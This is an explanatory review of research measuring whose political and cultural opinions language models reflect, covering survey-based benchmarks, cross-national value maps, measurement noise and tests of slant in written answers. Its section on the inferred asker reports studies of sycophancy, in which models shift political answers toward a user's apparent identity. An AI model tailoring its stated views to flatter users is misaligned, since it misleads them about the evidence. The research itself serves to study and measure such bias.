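# Whose opinions language models reflect: measuring political and cultural values in AI systems

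## US opinion polls put to language models

A large language model is a program that, given some text, computes how likely each possible next word is. Assistants such as ChatGPT run on these models, and people ask them all sorts of questions, including some with no correct answer, like whether abortion should be legal or whether a decline in organized religion is bad for society. The model may take a side, hedge or decline to answer, but any of these responses is closer to some people's views than to others'. Researchers have tried to measure whose views the responses are closest to, often by giving models the same questionnaires that pollsters give to people.

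The basic unit of these studies is the *opinion distribution*. For a group of people, this is the share of respondents who chose each answer to a survey question. For a model, it is the share of the model's probability that falls on each answer. A researcher with access to those probabilities can measure this directly by entering the question, its options lettered A to D, and the word "Answer:", then recording the probability that each letter comes next. Suppose the model puts 30 percent on "A", 15 on "B", 10 on "C" and 5 on "D", with the other 40 percent on text that isn't an answer. The researcher discards the 40 percent and rescales the rest to total 100, which gives 50, 25, 17 and 8 percent after rounding.

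Poll results depend a good deal on the kind of model. A *base model* has learned only to predict text, mostly from the internet. Companies turn base models into assistants by training them further on example answers, people's ratings of answers, or written principles. The result is a *feedback-tuned model*. The people who write and rate the answers have opinions of their own, which tuning can also pass on to the model.

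### OpinionQA and its score

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, turned this idea into a large-scale measurement. They took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 polls that the Pew Research Center, a US polling organization, ran between 2017 and 2021 on subjects from guns to family life. Pew records who its respondents are, so the questions come with opinion distributions for the US public as a whole and for 60 groups within it, such as Democrats, Mormons or people over 65. The authors named the dataset OpinionQA and put it to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, four of them base models and five feedback-tuned. (It covers only the US, one of the Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic or "WEIRD" societies, from which many others differ.)

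To compare a model with a group they needed a score, and the obvious candidates have a flaw. Survey options usually come in an order, such as "a great deal", "a fair amount", "not too much", "not at all". If every person answers "a great deal", a model that answers "a fair amount" is nearly right and one that answers "not at all" is as wrong as it can be. A measure that compares the shares option by option rates both models as equally and totally wrong. Santurkar and colleagues therefore used the 1-Wasserstein distance (WD), which treats the two distributions as piles of sand on numbered spots and asks for the cheapest way to turn one into the other, where moving all the sand by one spot costs 1. With N options the distance can be at most N − 1, so they defined the score for a question as

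$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{WD}}{N-1}$$

and averaged it over all questions. A score of 1 means identical distributions. The model that answers "a fair amount" above would get 0.67 and the one that answers "not at all" would get 0. They left refusals out of the distance, since "refused" has no place in the order, and put a final option such as "neither" in the middle of the scale. Their own name for the score is "alignment", but that word usually means the wider aim of making AI act on the right values; *opinion match* is less confusing.

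Here is the score at work on one question with four options.

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 | WD | Opinion match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The public | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | – | – |
| Opinionated model | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0% | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Uniform guesser | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Always option 2 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Always option 4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 2.00 | 0.33 |

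A quick way to calculate the distance for ordered options is to add up the gaps between the two sets of running totals, counting from the left. The public's running totals are 40, 70 and 90 percent, and the opinionated model's are 5, 95 and 100. The gaps are therefore 35, 25 and 10 points, and the distance is 0.70.

The uniform guesser scores highest, even though it has no information about the question. It beats a model that puts nearly all its weight on a popular answer because the public's answers are spread out. A model that always gives one answer does best here with option 2, and it cannot score above 0.73. A high opinion match can therefore come from resembling the public or from spreading answers evenly across the options, and the score alone does not distinguish the two.

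### What the models of 2023 answered

All 60 human groups matched the US public more closely than any of the nine models did. Most models matched the public about as well as Democrats and Republicans match each other on climate change. The smallest base model, ada, scored highest, at a little over 0.82. It has 350 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), compared with 175 billion for the larger davinci. The model text-davinci-003, one of OpenAI's newer feedback-tuned models at the time, scored lowest, at about 0.70.

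Opinion match with particular groups shows what tuning did:

| Group | ada (base) | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 (tuned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.811 | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.822 | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.798 | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.833 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income $100,000 or more | 0.807 | 0.777 | 0.708 |
| Aged 18–29 | 0.828 | 0.795 | 0.700 |
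| Aged 65 or over | 0.800 | 0.770 | 0.698 |

The base models best matched moderates and people on low incomes, while OpenAI's tuned models best matched liberals, the well educated and the well-off. Tuning does not have to produce this shift, since AI21's tuned model stayed close to the base models. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 matched liberals less closely than davinci did, but its match with everybody else fell further, so the common summary that "tuning made the models liberal" is right only in a relative sense.

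The score fell for every group because text-davinci-003 put more than 99 percent of its probability on a single option for most questions. Asked about Joe Biden, it gave an approval rate above 99 percent, higher than any sizeable group of Americans would give, including Democrats. When Santurkar and colleagues kept only each group's most popular answer to each question, text-davinci-003 lined up well with liberals and moderates. It gave the typical liberal's answer but showed none of the disagreement among liberals, which they compare to a caricature. As the example above shows, leaving out that disagreement is enough to lower the score.

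Later models show the same loss of variety. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, compared three base models with their tuned versions on 59 Pew questions about the economy. To avoid lettered options, they had the models answer as interview subjects and had another model sort the answers into Pew's categories. The base versions came closer to the human distributions in every comparison, and the wording of the tuned versions' answers was 8 to 14 times more repetitive. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that three of four small open models showed between a third and two thirds of the human variety on opinion surveys. Further training on human survey answers brought them closer to the human level.

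Santurkar and colleagues also tried *steering*, or telling the model in the prompt to answer as a member of some group. They tested this with 22 groups and 500 contentious questions. They described each group in three ways and counted whichever description worked best on each question, which makes steering look more effective. Most models moved modestly closer to the group's opinions, but the gains were roughly equal across groups, so the models still matched some groups better than others.

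That result needs updating, because recent models are much better at stating what percentage of Republicans would choose each option than at answering as a Republican would. In *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025), Claude 3.5's estimates of how each age group in OpinionQA answered scored about 92 out of 100 for their match with the real answers. Grief-Albert and colleagues found that tuned models were generally better than base models at this task, even though the same tuned models roughly doubled the real differences between groups when they played the respondents. Tuned models evidently still have knowledge of what people think, but the answers they give as respondents don't reflect it.

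The models were not consistent across topics either. The group that a model matched best overall was also its best match on only 39 to 62 percent of the 23 topics, depending on the model. Even text-davinci-003 matched conservatives best on religion. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) later found the same inconsistency in 43 models, which looked moderate overall because their strongly partisan positions on different topics cancelled out. Many voters look moderate for the same reason, so inconsistency is not obviously a defect.

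Santurkar and colleagues call OpinionQA a probe for finding misrepresentation. They say developers should not optimize for it, because a model that matched the public perfectly would reproduce the public's prejudices, and because no single distribution of answers can match both Democrats and Republicans on guns. In Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models* (2023), Santurkar said of the two directions of bias, "We're not saying whether either is good or bad here."

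### Near-random answers and the letter A

The smallest base model's first place is reason for suspicion. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) tested the unflattering explanation. They gave 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, the US Census Bureau's yearly questionnaire on topics such as sex, health insurance and employment, and read the answer probabilities in the standard way.

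All the models favored whichever answer was labeled A. In the smaller models, this bias outweighed everything else. Reversing the two options for "sex" changed the population GPT-2 appeared to represent from mostly male to mostly female. To remove the effect, the study averaged each model's answers over every possible order of the options, or a large sample of orders. The base models' answers were then close to uniform, whatever the question. The tuned models' answers varied more from question to question but were not consistently closer to the census. Even GPT-4, the best of them, was closer to the census than to a uniform guess on only 6 of the 25 questions.

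A uniform guesser appears to represent some groups better than others. It scores 0.83 against the public in the example above (40/30/20/10) but 0.63 against a more united group that answers 70/20/10/0, only because the public's answers are more evenly spread. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues reexamined the Pew questions, they found that the more evenly a group's answers were spread, the better models appeared to match it. Low earners, moderates, Protestants and Catholics, whom base models had appeared to represent best, have the most even answers in their categories. People over 65 and the widowed, whom Santurkar and colleagues had identified (along with Mormons) as poorly represented, have the least even.

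The objection looks right for those neglected groups. Santurkar and colleagues had suggested that models matched older people's opinions poorly because the workers who supplied OpenAI's feedback included almost no older people. If so, the age gap should be widest in the tuned models. In their figures, however, the base model ada matches the young better than the old by 0.028, while the tuned model text-davinci-003 does so by only 0.002.

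Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues say the liberal shift could also come from labeling and ordering effects, but here their argument is less convincing. A model that puts 99 percent of its probability on one option is not guessing uniformly. And when Santurkar and colleagues shuffled the answer options, text-davinci-003 still matched liberals (0.708) better than the very conservative (0.639), a slightly wider gap than before. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues themselves found that, before averaging over answer orders, the three models trained with the most computing power did not match groups according to how evenly the groups' answers were spread. The problem may shrink as models get better at multiple-choice questions. Grief-Albert and colleagues, who used an interview method, included a uniform guesser for comparison. Their base models beat it in 20 of 21 comparisons by Wasserstein distance,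 but in only 11 of 21 by a measure that ignores the order of the options. Base models therefore carry some information about public opinion, which the method used in 2023 was poor at extracting.

If models do lean liberal, part of that lean may predate tuning. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) counted about three left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, on average, across several open training datasets. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) notes that base models often ramble or ignore the question, which makes their politics hard to measure, and that some of the lean's apparent growth during tuning could be an artifact of this difficulty.

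Feedback can move a model's opinions. In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) trained two identical copies of each of three models on simulated feedback, 90 percent of it from Democrats for one copy and 90 percent from Republicans for the other. Depending on the model, the copies chose different answers on 12 to 41 percent of partisan questions that had not appeared in training, and the average difference went in the expected direction in every run. A 90/10 split is probably far more lopsided than any real pool of raters, so the study demonstrates a mechanism but does not settle what happened at OpenAI.

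### Who the model takes the asker to be

All these measurements treat a question with no context and no identified asker as a neutral prompt. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) doubt that such a prompt exists. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to adapt its answers to the user's apparent beliefs or wishes. If models do this, the result of a political test may depend on who appears to be giving it.

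Researchers collected 30,990 responses from six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on Pew questions and two political quizzes. When given no information about the asker, the models still showed the lean seen in 2023. Their answers were closer to those of Democrats than to those of Republicans on 57 to 63 percent of 1,540 Pew questions, and on 70 to 77 percent of the 500 questions that divide the parties most. That second share fell to 14 to 43 percent when each of the 500 questions was preceded by the sentence "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." It rose to 85 to 93 percent when the sentence said "progressive Democrat" instead. The results hardly changed when the asker claimed to be a university researcher auditing AI.

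The conservative cue moved the models by 28 to 62 percentage points, and the progressive cue by only 10 to 17. Measured by Wasserstein distance, the gap is even larger, at about eight to one. Törnberg and Schimmel favor a ceiling effect as the explanation over a particular tendency to accommodate conservative users, since models that already side with Democrats on three questions in four have little room to move further left. They note that the models that initially leaned furthest left moved furthest right under the conservative cue (a correlation of 0.80) and moved least under the progressive one. This is thin evidence, because there were only six models and a model that starts further left has more room to move right anyway. The measure also contributes to the ceiling, because the main experiment took one answer per question, and a single answer can only get so close to the views of a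 group whose members disagree, as the "always option 2" model showed.

They explain the starting point by arguing that a bare survey question already suggests a particular kind of asker. On the 30 most partisan questions, they had the models first name the answer "the person asking this question wants to hear". Without any cue about the asker, the models named the Democrats' preferred option 75 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent when the asker was an avowed progressive and 19 percent when the asker was an avowed conservative. When asked to describe the likely asker in their own words, the models nearly always described a researcher, pollster or academic, and usually cited the multiple-choice format as evidence.

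This is suggestive, but as the authors acknowledge, a model's explanation of its answer may not match the computation that produced it. Their supplement also reports that the imagined researcher scores 3.9 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), which is odd for someone who supposedly wants Democratic answers three times out of four. Perhaps the models, lacking any cue, named the answer they would have given anyway and attributed it to the researcher.

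One could also object that "as a conservative Republican" works as an instruction to produce conservative content. Törnberg and Schimmel grant that this almost certainly explains some of the effect, but argue that it cannot explain all of it. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) provide independent support in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*. They had 13 models write short commentaries on news items, and found that describing the user's political type, without stating any opinion, shifted the stance of all 13 toward what such a user would presumably think. Sensitivity to a label and sensitivity to a stated opinion were different traits, and the models most prone to one tended to be least prone to the other.

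Törnberg and Schimmel call the left lean "real" under the prompts that earlier studies used, but they reject reading it as a fixed position that a model carries from one conversation to the next. They do not claim that a neutral prompt would remove the lean, and their data suggest it would not. They tried three askers with no stated politics: an ordinary American answering a survey, a student doing civics homework and a retiree with a questionnaire that came in the mail. On the 30 most partisan questions, the conservative Republican asker moved the answers away from the Democrats' by 0.47 on a distance scale from 0 to 1. The ordinary American and the retiree moved them by about 0.03, and the student made no difference.

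## Cross-national surveys and psychological tests

The comparisons so far have involved only Americans. Republicans and Democrats disagree about guns, but both might still find a model's answers more familiar than most people in Pakistan or Ethiopia would. To check, researchers use surveys that ask people in many countries the same questions. The best known is the World Values Survey (WVS), which has asked national samples about religion, family, politics and trust since 1981.

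### GlobalOpinionQA

In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) at the AI company Anthropic applied the OpinionQA approach to cross-national surveys. Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, contains 2,556 multiple-choice questions, 2,203 from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the WVS. The questions include whether men make better business executives than women and whether employers should favor citizens over immigrants when jobs are scarce. The team tested one feedback-tuned model of the same type as Anthropic's assistant Claude. Most of the model's training text was in English and most of its human raters were North Americans, but Anthropic had also trained it on written principles, some of which encouraged it to consider perspectives from outside the US.

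As in OpinionQA, the researchers compared opinion distributions, here the model's and each country's. Their similarity score is 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance, averaged over all questions. To calculate this distance for two distributions *P* and *Q*, one averages them option by option to get *M*, then measures how far each departs from that average:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q)=\sqrt{\tfrac12\sum_i P_i\log_2\frac{P_i}{M_i}+\tfrac12\sum_i Q_i\log_2\frac{Q_i}{M_i}}$$

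Unlike the OpinionQA score, this one ignores the order of the options, so a nearby answer scores no better than the opposite one. Ignoring the order can be reasonable when the options include "depends on the situation", which has no obvious place in a sequence. But the measure heavily penalizes models that put all their probability on one answer. In the earlier example of a public split 40/30/20/10, the uniform guesser scores 0.80 and the opinionated model 0.44, compared with 0.83 and 0.77 under the OpinionQA score.

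When the team asked the questions as written, the model's answers were most similar to those of people in the US, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries, but even these could still differ considerably from the model's. Asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35 percent. In the survey, 41.2 percent of Americans, 48.67 percent of Turks and 83.08 percent of Russians chose the economy. Americans were the closest of the three to the model, but they were about 40 points away from it and only about 7 points away from Turks.

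Durmus and colleagues also varied the amount of feedback training and were surprised to find that it had no strong effect on whose opinions the answers resembled. This counts somewhat against the theory that American raters made the model's opinions American, but doesn't refute it, because the experiment changed the amount of feedback and not the sort of people who gave it. The result also suggests that much of the resemblance was in place before tuning or arose early in it.

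### Naming a country and changing the language

In a second condition, the researchers asked the model how someone from a particular country would respond, for each of six countries. By the similarity score, its answers generally became most similar to those of the country named. Individual answers could still be far off. One question was whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. About 31 percent of both Americans and Russians call it unacceptable. When no country was named, the model put 0.8 percent on "morally unacceptable" and 67.3 percent on "depends on the situation". When asked how a Russian would answer, it put 73.9 percent on "unacceptable" and 0.5 percent on "acceptable", and its written explanation cited Orthodox Christian morality and traditional family values.

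The model's answer did not match the most common Russian answer, which was "acceptable", at 42.1 percent. It also didn't show how much Russians disagree with one another, though no single answer could. An average score can evidently improve while some of the individual answers become stereotypes.

The third condition was translation into Russian, Chinese or Turkish, with native speakers on the team checking the results. It did not bring the answers closer to the people who speak those languages. Questions in Russian still got answers more like those of Americans, Canadians and some Europeans than like those of Russians. On whether people should be free to call publicly for violent protests, 57 percent of Turks said the government should be able to stop them. Asked in Turkish, the model defended free speech. Asked in English how someone from Turkey would answer, it chose the option most Turks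 chose. So the model had some information about Turkish opinion, but it didn't take a question in Turkish as a request for a Turkish opinion. (Arguably it shouldn't.)

This result came from one 2023 model, but later work with more models found similar results. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) put 63 survey questions to ten models from American, European and Chinese companies, in 11 languages, and collected 332,640 responses. Naming a country in the prompt improved the match with its people's answers more than using its language did, and doing both was no better than naming the country in English. Whatever the prompt, the models leaned toward the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the US and Japan. Some responses also contained clichés, including several in which Llama, prompted to answer as a Russian, began with "Comrade, my answer is…".

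The study also found a problem with the plain question. Unless the prompt tells a model to answer as a human, it may answer sometimes as a human and sometimes as a machine, and averaging the two kinds of answer doesn't describe anyone's values. When asked how important leisure time is, GPT-4 sometimes chose "very important" and sometimes "not at all important", on the grounds that an artificial intelligence doesn't need leisure.

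Country prompts can also make countries seem too similar, which is the opposite of caricature. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models' portrayals of different countries clustered near the middle of almost every value dimension and were much more alike than the countries are. A model can make both errors by exaggerating on the few topics for which a country has a reputation and giving middling answers on the rest.

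Language does affect how much models' answers favor a government. Why Evolution Is True's *More biases of AI models* (2026), a blog post, quotes The Economist's account of work by Hannah Waight and colleagues, who put politically charged questions to GPT-3.5 and other models in English and 37 other languages. The less free a country's media, the more the answers in its language favored its regime, compared with the answers in English. Waight and colleagues attribute this to state-controlled media in the training text. Their finding is compatible with the Russian result above, because a government's line can differ from the opinions of the people who live under it.

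### Which Humans?

Psychologists have also compared models with many nations, because AI researchers often report that a model performs like "humans", as if people everywhere responded to psychological tests in the same way. In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) object that responses differ between populations and that the usual test subjects, who come from WEIRD societies, are unusual by world standards. They compared WVS answers from 94,278 people in 65 nations with the answers one of OpenAI's GPT models gave to the same questions. They collected 1,000 answers to each question from the model, to imitate a national sample, and had 262 variables left after cleaning the data.

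For their main result, they first calculated the correlation between each nation's average answers and GPT's across all the variables, to measure how closely GPT resembles that nation. They then compared these scores with a published measure of each nation's cultural distance from the US, available for 49 of the nations. The correlation was −.70, meaning that GPT tended to resemble a nation less the more culturally distant it was from the US. Because the first step uses only averages, GPT's lack of variety doesn't lower these scores as it lowers opinion match.

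Atari and colleagues also correlated the resemblance with the UN's Human Development Index (.85), income per head (.85) and the share of people online (.69). They present these figures as confirmation of the result, since WEIRD societies are by definition rich and educated. But two of the three correlations are stronger than the one with cultural distance, so the data can't establish that the US has a special role. GPT may resemble people in rich countries generally, including Americans.

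Two other tests in the study don't ask for opinions. One is the *triad task*, in which a person sees three words, such as "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", and says which two are most closely related. Psychologists call it analytic thinking to pair hair with beard, because they belong to the same category, and holistic thinking to pair hair with shampoo, because they go together in everyday life. People in WEIRD societies pair by category more often. GPT completed 20 such triads 1,100 times, and among 31 human populations, its results were closest to those from the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. Nearly all the human data came from visitors to a psychology website, who may not be typical of their countries.

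In the other test, people complete sentences that begin "I am…". Those in WEIRD societies tend to give personal traits ("I am hard-working"), while people elsewhere more often mention family ties and social roles. Atari and colleagues asked GPT to list ten ways "an average person" might complete the sentence, rather than to describe itself, and it gave mostly personal traits. The test therefore measures how the model describes people in general, and that description is wrong on this point because most people are not WEIRD. However, the request was in English, and the model may have taken "an average person" to mean an average English speaker, much as the models in Törnberg and Schimmel's experiments took survey questions to come from a pollster.

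### An outlier with Western neighbors

*Which Humans?* makes two claims about GPT that people citing the paper often merge. The first is that GPT most resembles WEIRD populations. In a cluster analysis, it was closest to the US and Uruguay, then to a group that included Canada, Great Britain, Australia, Germany and the Netherlands, and it was farthest from countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. The second is that GPT is an outlier among human populations. When the researchers reduced their variables to fewer underlying dimensions, GPT stood apart from the nations on the third and fourth.

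Both can be true at once. On the question about democracy and the economy, the model was far from all three publics but nearest to the Americans. The two problems have different remedies. Training a model on more text from Pakistan might change which nations it resembles most but still leave it unlike any of them.

More recent tests show the same combination. Many of them use the cultural map of the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel, which places countries on two axes, one from traditional to secular values and the other from "survival" (emphasizing economic and physical security) to "self-expression" (emphasizing personal freedom). Ten survey items on matters such as God, abortion, national pride and trust in other people determine a country's position. In a 2024 study in *PNAS Nexus*, Tao and colleagues put these items to five GPT models, whose answers placed them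 near the English-speaking countries and Protestant Europe. In 2026 The Economist tested 25 frontier models with WVS questions. According to Why Evolution Is True, most of them fell in the same secular, self-expressive quarter of the map as the rich democracies, but generally further out than those countries. The exception was Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, which was high on self-expression but more traditional than nearly every country.

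A model can be further out than any country without being unusual for a person, because a country's position is an average over people who disagree, which pulls it toward the middle. Asked to rate from 1 to 10 how justifiable homosexuality is, GPT-4o answers 10 every time. Many people would also answer 10, but no country averages 10, because some of its people answer 1. A model that always answers like a very liberal Swede will be an outlier among countries but not among Swedes. This is the same caricature problem that OpinionQA found with political parties.

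Studies differ on whether a model's values match those of its home country. An early comparison found individualist values in two American models and collectivist values in two Chinese ones, but its human benchmark was a single sample of 30 people. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) compared ten Chinese and ten American models with respondents from both countries, and reports that US values persist in the Chinese models. The likely cause is the training text. The Economist also tested Talkie, a model trained only on text from before 1931. Its answers rated God as extremely important and described the model as "very proud to be a citizen of Great Britain".

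### Differences within countries

National averages hide differences between people in the same country. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, compared ten commercial models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with 50,116 individual respondents to the European Social Survey in 30 countries. They asked each model every question 20 times, took its most frequent answer, and scored each person from 0 to 1 by how close that answer was to the person's own.

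Within Europe, the models' answers were again closer to those of richer and more educated people. The match was 0.039 higher for people who live comfortably on their income than for those who find it very difficult. It was 0.051 higher for Protestants than for Muslims, who had the lowest match of any social group. Countries differed more than these groups did, with a gap of 0.090 between Sweden, the highest, and Bulgaria, the lowest. Reweighting the samples to give every country the same mix of ages, incomes, religions and other characteristics hardly reduced the differences between countries.

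Some results don't fit the idea that models reproduce the opinions of the people who write online text. The models matched the heaviest internet users well, but they also matched people who spend little or no time online. Among types of residence, they best matched people living on farms or in the countryside.

Country of residence alone accounted for between 7 and 28 percent of the variation in individual scores, depending on the model. Country and 15 personal characteristics together accounted for at most 43 percent, so more than half of the variation is among people who share a country and those characteristics. For most of the models, country explained much less on a subset of 21 questions about abstract personal values, so a finding that a model "has Swedish values" may depend a good deal on how many of the questions concern issues on which Swedish politics is distinctive.

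Giving moderate answers can also raise a model's score. Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large had the two highest overall matches, and Wightman and colleagues note that both tend to answer at the midpoint of the scale, which is never very far from anyone's answer. They checked whether some groups' tendency to give extreme answers could explain the main patterns and concluded that it could not, though it may contribute to the results for those two models.

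### How much of a position is noise

Placing a model on a cultural map assumes that it has a consistent position. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested three assumptions behind such work: that a model's cultural leaning doesn't depend on the design of the test, that its leaning on some issues predicts its leaning on others, and that prompts can reliably make it represent a given culture. They found failures of all three assumptions across five frontier models.

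A technical setting that many papers barely mention can greatly change how closely a model's survey answers match those of a population. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026), a small Mistral model answered the same questions under two settings, reasoning briefly before each answer. When it drew its answers at random according to their probabilities, its average squared difference from Americans was 0.022, about the same as between two Western countries. When it always took the most probable next word, the difference was 0.188. For comparison, Germany and Iran differ by 0.069.

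Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, tried to measure this instability for the cultural map itself. They put the ten items to 12 models and calculated a noise-to-signal ratio for each pair of a model and a question:

$$\mathrm{NSR}=\frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}+\sigma_{\text{prompt}}}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}}$$

Each σ is a standard deviation. The first measures how much the model's answers vary when the same prompt is repeated ten times. The second measures how much they vary across 30 versions of the instructions, which differ in tone (neutral, friendly or combative) and in small details such as "an average human being" or "a typical person". The third measures how much the average answers of the different models vary. A ratio above 1 means that a model's own answers vary more than the models typically differ from each other.

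The ratio was above 1 for 49 of 117 pairs, or 42 percent. It exceeded 1 on six of the ten questions for GPT-4o and on two for the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Tone alone moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.4 units on the map, about the distance between GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Two models could not be placed on the map because they refused some of the questions. Llama 3.1 would not rate homosexuality or abortion, and AceGPT, a model built for Arabic speakers, would not answer on national pride. Such refusals are a serious problem because the most sensitive questions are also among those that best separate cultures.

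Even so, Nguyen and Ahmad found the same Western cluster. All ten models they could place were in the self-expressive half of the map, and the models' average position was close to the one Tao and colleagues had reported. The friendly and combative tones mostly moved models further in the secular, self-expressive direction.

Both results can hold because the "signal" in the ratio's denominator is the spread between models, so the ratio tests whether one can tell models apart. If all 12 models gave nearly the same Western answer, that spread would be tiny and the ratio would be large, even if the finding that they were all Western was secure. Testing that finding would require comparing the noise with the spread between countries. The cutoff of 1 is also strict. If a model's answers vary by 0.5 across repetitions and 1.0 across wordings, and the models differ by 1.2, adding the two sources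 of noise gives a ratio of 1.25. Taking the square root of the sum of their squares, the usual way to combine independent errors, gives 0.93, which would pass. The ratio also describes a single run of the survey, and averaging over many wordings would remove some of the noise.

Nine of the 12 models are also small, with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and even the large ones are no longer current. Larger models may give steadier answers, but Nguyen and Ahmad found that Claude Sonnet 4.6, the newest model they tested, departed from its original answer on homosexuality in 25 of 29 rewordings.

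Nguyen and Ahmad go further and suggest that the Western lean may come less from training text than from the test, a ten-item survey in English. They point out that the Chinese Qwen models fall in the same half of the map as the American ones and that AceGPT did not move toward Arab countries. The second point is weak, since AceGPT's refusals left it without a valid position. Durmus and colleagues also used 2,556 questions, Atari and colleagues 262 variables, and Wightman and colleagues a different survey, and all found the closest match in rich Western countries, so the small set of items can't be the cause. English might be part of it, but the 2025 study in 11 languages found much the same lean in all of them.

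## Political slant in written answers and everyday use

People ask AI assistants to explain a policy, draft a letter to the editor or help them decide how to vote, but few give them a questionnaire. The assistant's written replies can have a *political slant*, a systematic tilt toward one political side relative to some reference point. Answers to multiple-choice questions have turned out to be a poor guide to the slant of written replies.

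### Why researchers moved to free text

Much of the early work used the Political Compass Test, an online quiz of 62 propositions such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". For each proposition, respondents choose one of four options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The quiz then places them on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian.

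Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, reviewed 12 papers that had given language models the Political Compass Test and found that ten had used prompts that pressed the model to pick an option. When the researchers tested ten models without that pressure, four never picked an option, and even the model that did so most often picked none for about a quarter of the propositions. In a sample of 100 such non-answers, 95 included a statement that the model couldn't express an opinion, and 63 gave arguments for both sides. If a model picks an option only when pressed, its choice is weak evidence of what it would tell a user.

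Small changes in wording also changed the answers. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view". Ten such rewordings moved its overall position by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same compass.

The researchers then had GPT-3.5 and a Mistral model respond in prose, for example as a blog post, and take a clear stance. On about a third of the propositions, the model mostly agreed in the multiple-choice version and mostly disagreed in prose. The reverse never happened, which suggests a habit of agreeing with quiz statements, or of disagreeing in essays, more than a second set of politics. GPT-3.5 also took opposite positions on 13 propositions depending on the kind of prose requested. Röttger and colleagues therefore recommend "local" claims about how a model behaves in a particular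 use over general claims about its politics.

The problem persists in models much newer than those. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, gave the same quiz to eight open models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families. They sampled 300 set-ups per model, varying the language (14 in all), the instructions, the answer format and the order of the options. The larger models were left-libertarian on average. Changing the language alone often moved a model's score by 0.5 to 0.8 points on axes that run from −10 to 10.

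They also reconstructed the quiz's unpublished scoring formula and used it to calculate how a model would score if it ignored the questions. A model that always picks the first option listed, "strongly disagree", scores 4.36 points toward authoritarian. Averaging over reversed answer orders, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did with the census questions, puts that model in the exact center, so a model that looks centrist on this quiz may not be responding to its content. The smallest Gemma model was close to the center, and its individual answers pointed in the left-libertarian direction exactly half the time, as they would by chance. For the largest Gemma model, the share was about 70 percent.

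In a small English-only comparison, models' answers shifted left and toward the libertarian side when they wrote a free-text answer before choosing an option. The shift was about 0.7 points without extended reasoning, which is within the margin of error, and 1.5 to 1.9 points with it. In the 2024 experiments, writing in prose had moved the models' economic answers to the right. So no standard correction converts a quiz result into a prediction about prose.

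*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the quiz on the grounds that models lean the same way on many different questionnaires. That seems right about the direction of the lean, since the two models that Röttger and colleagues tested with reworded questions both stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant throughout. But the direction doesn't show how large the lean is, or whether users would ever encounter it.

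### Tests by OpenAI and Anthropic

Two AI companies published tests of written answers in late 2025. The one in OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) has about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five versions per topic, from charged liberal through neutral to charged conservative. On immigration, the neutral version asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy, while the charged conservative one begins "Our country is being invaded". A grader model scores each response from 0 to 1 for five kinds of bias:

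- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side when the user didn't ask for that
- refusing to engage without a good reason

OpenAI reports that its GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower than their predecessors on a scale of political bias. The older models' worst scores were 0.107 (GPT-4o) and 0.138 (o3), so the improvement amounts to a few hundredths. Bias appeared mainly in response to charged prompts, and charged liberal prompts had the largest effect. The scale measures the amount of bias but not its direction, so even when a model scores low, its remaining bias could mostly favor one side.

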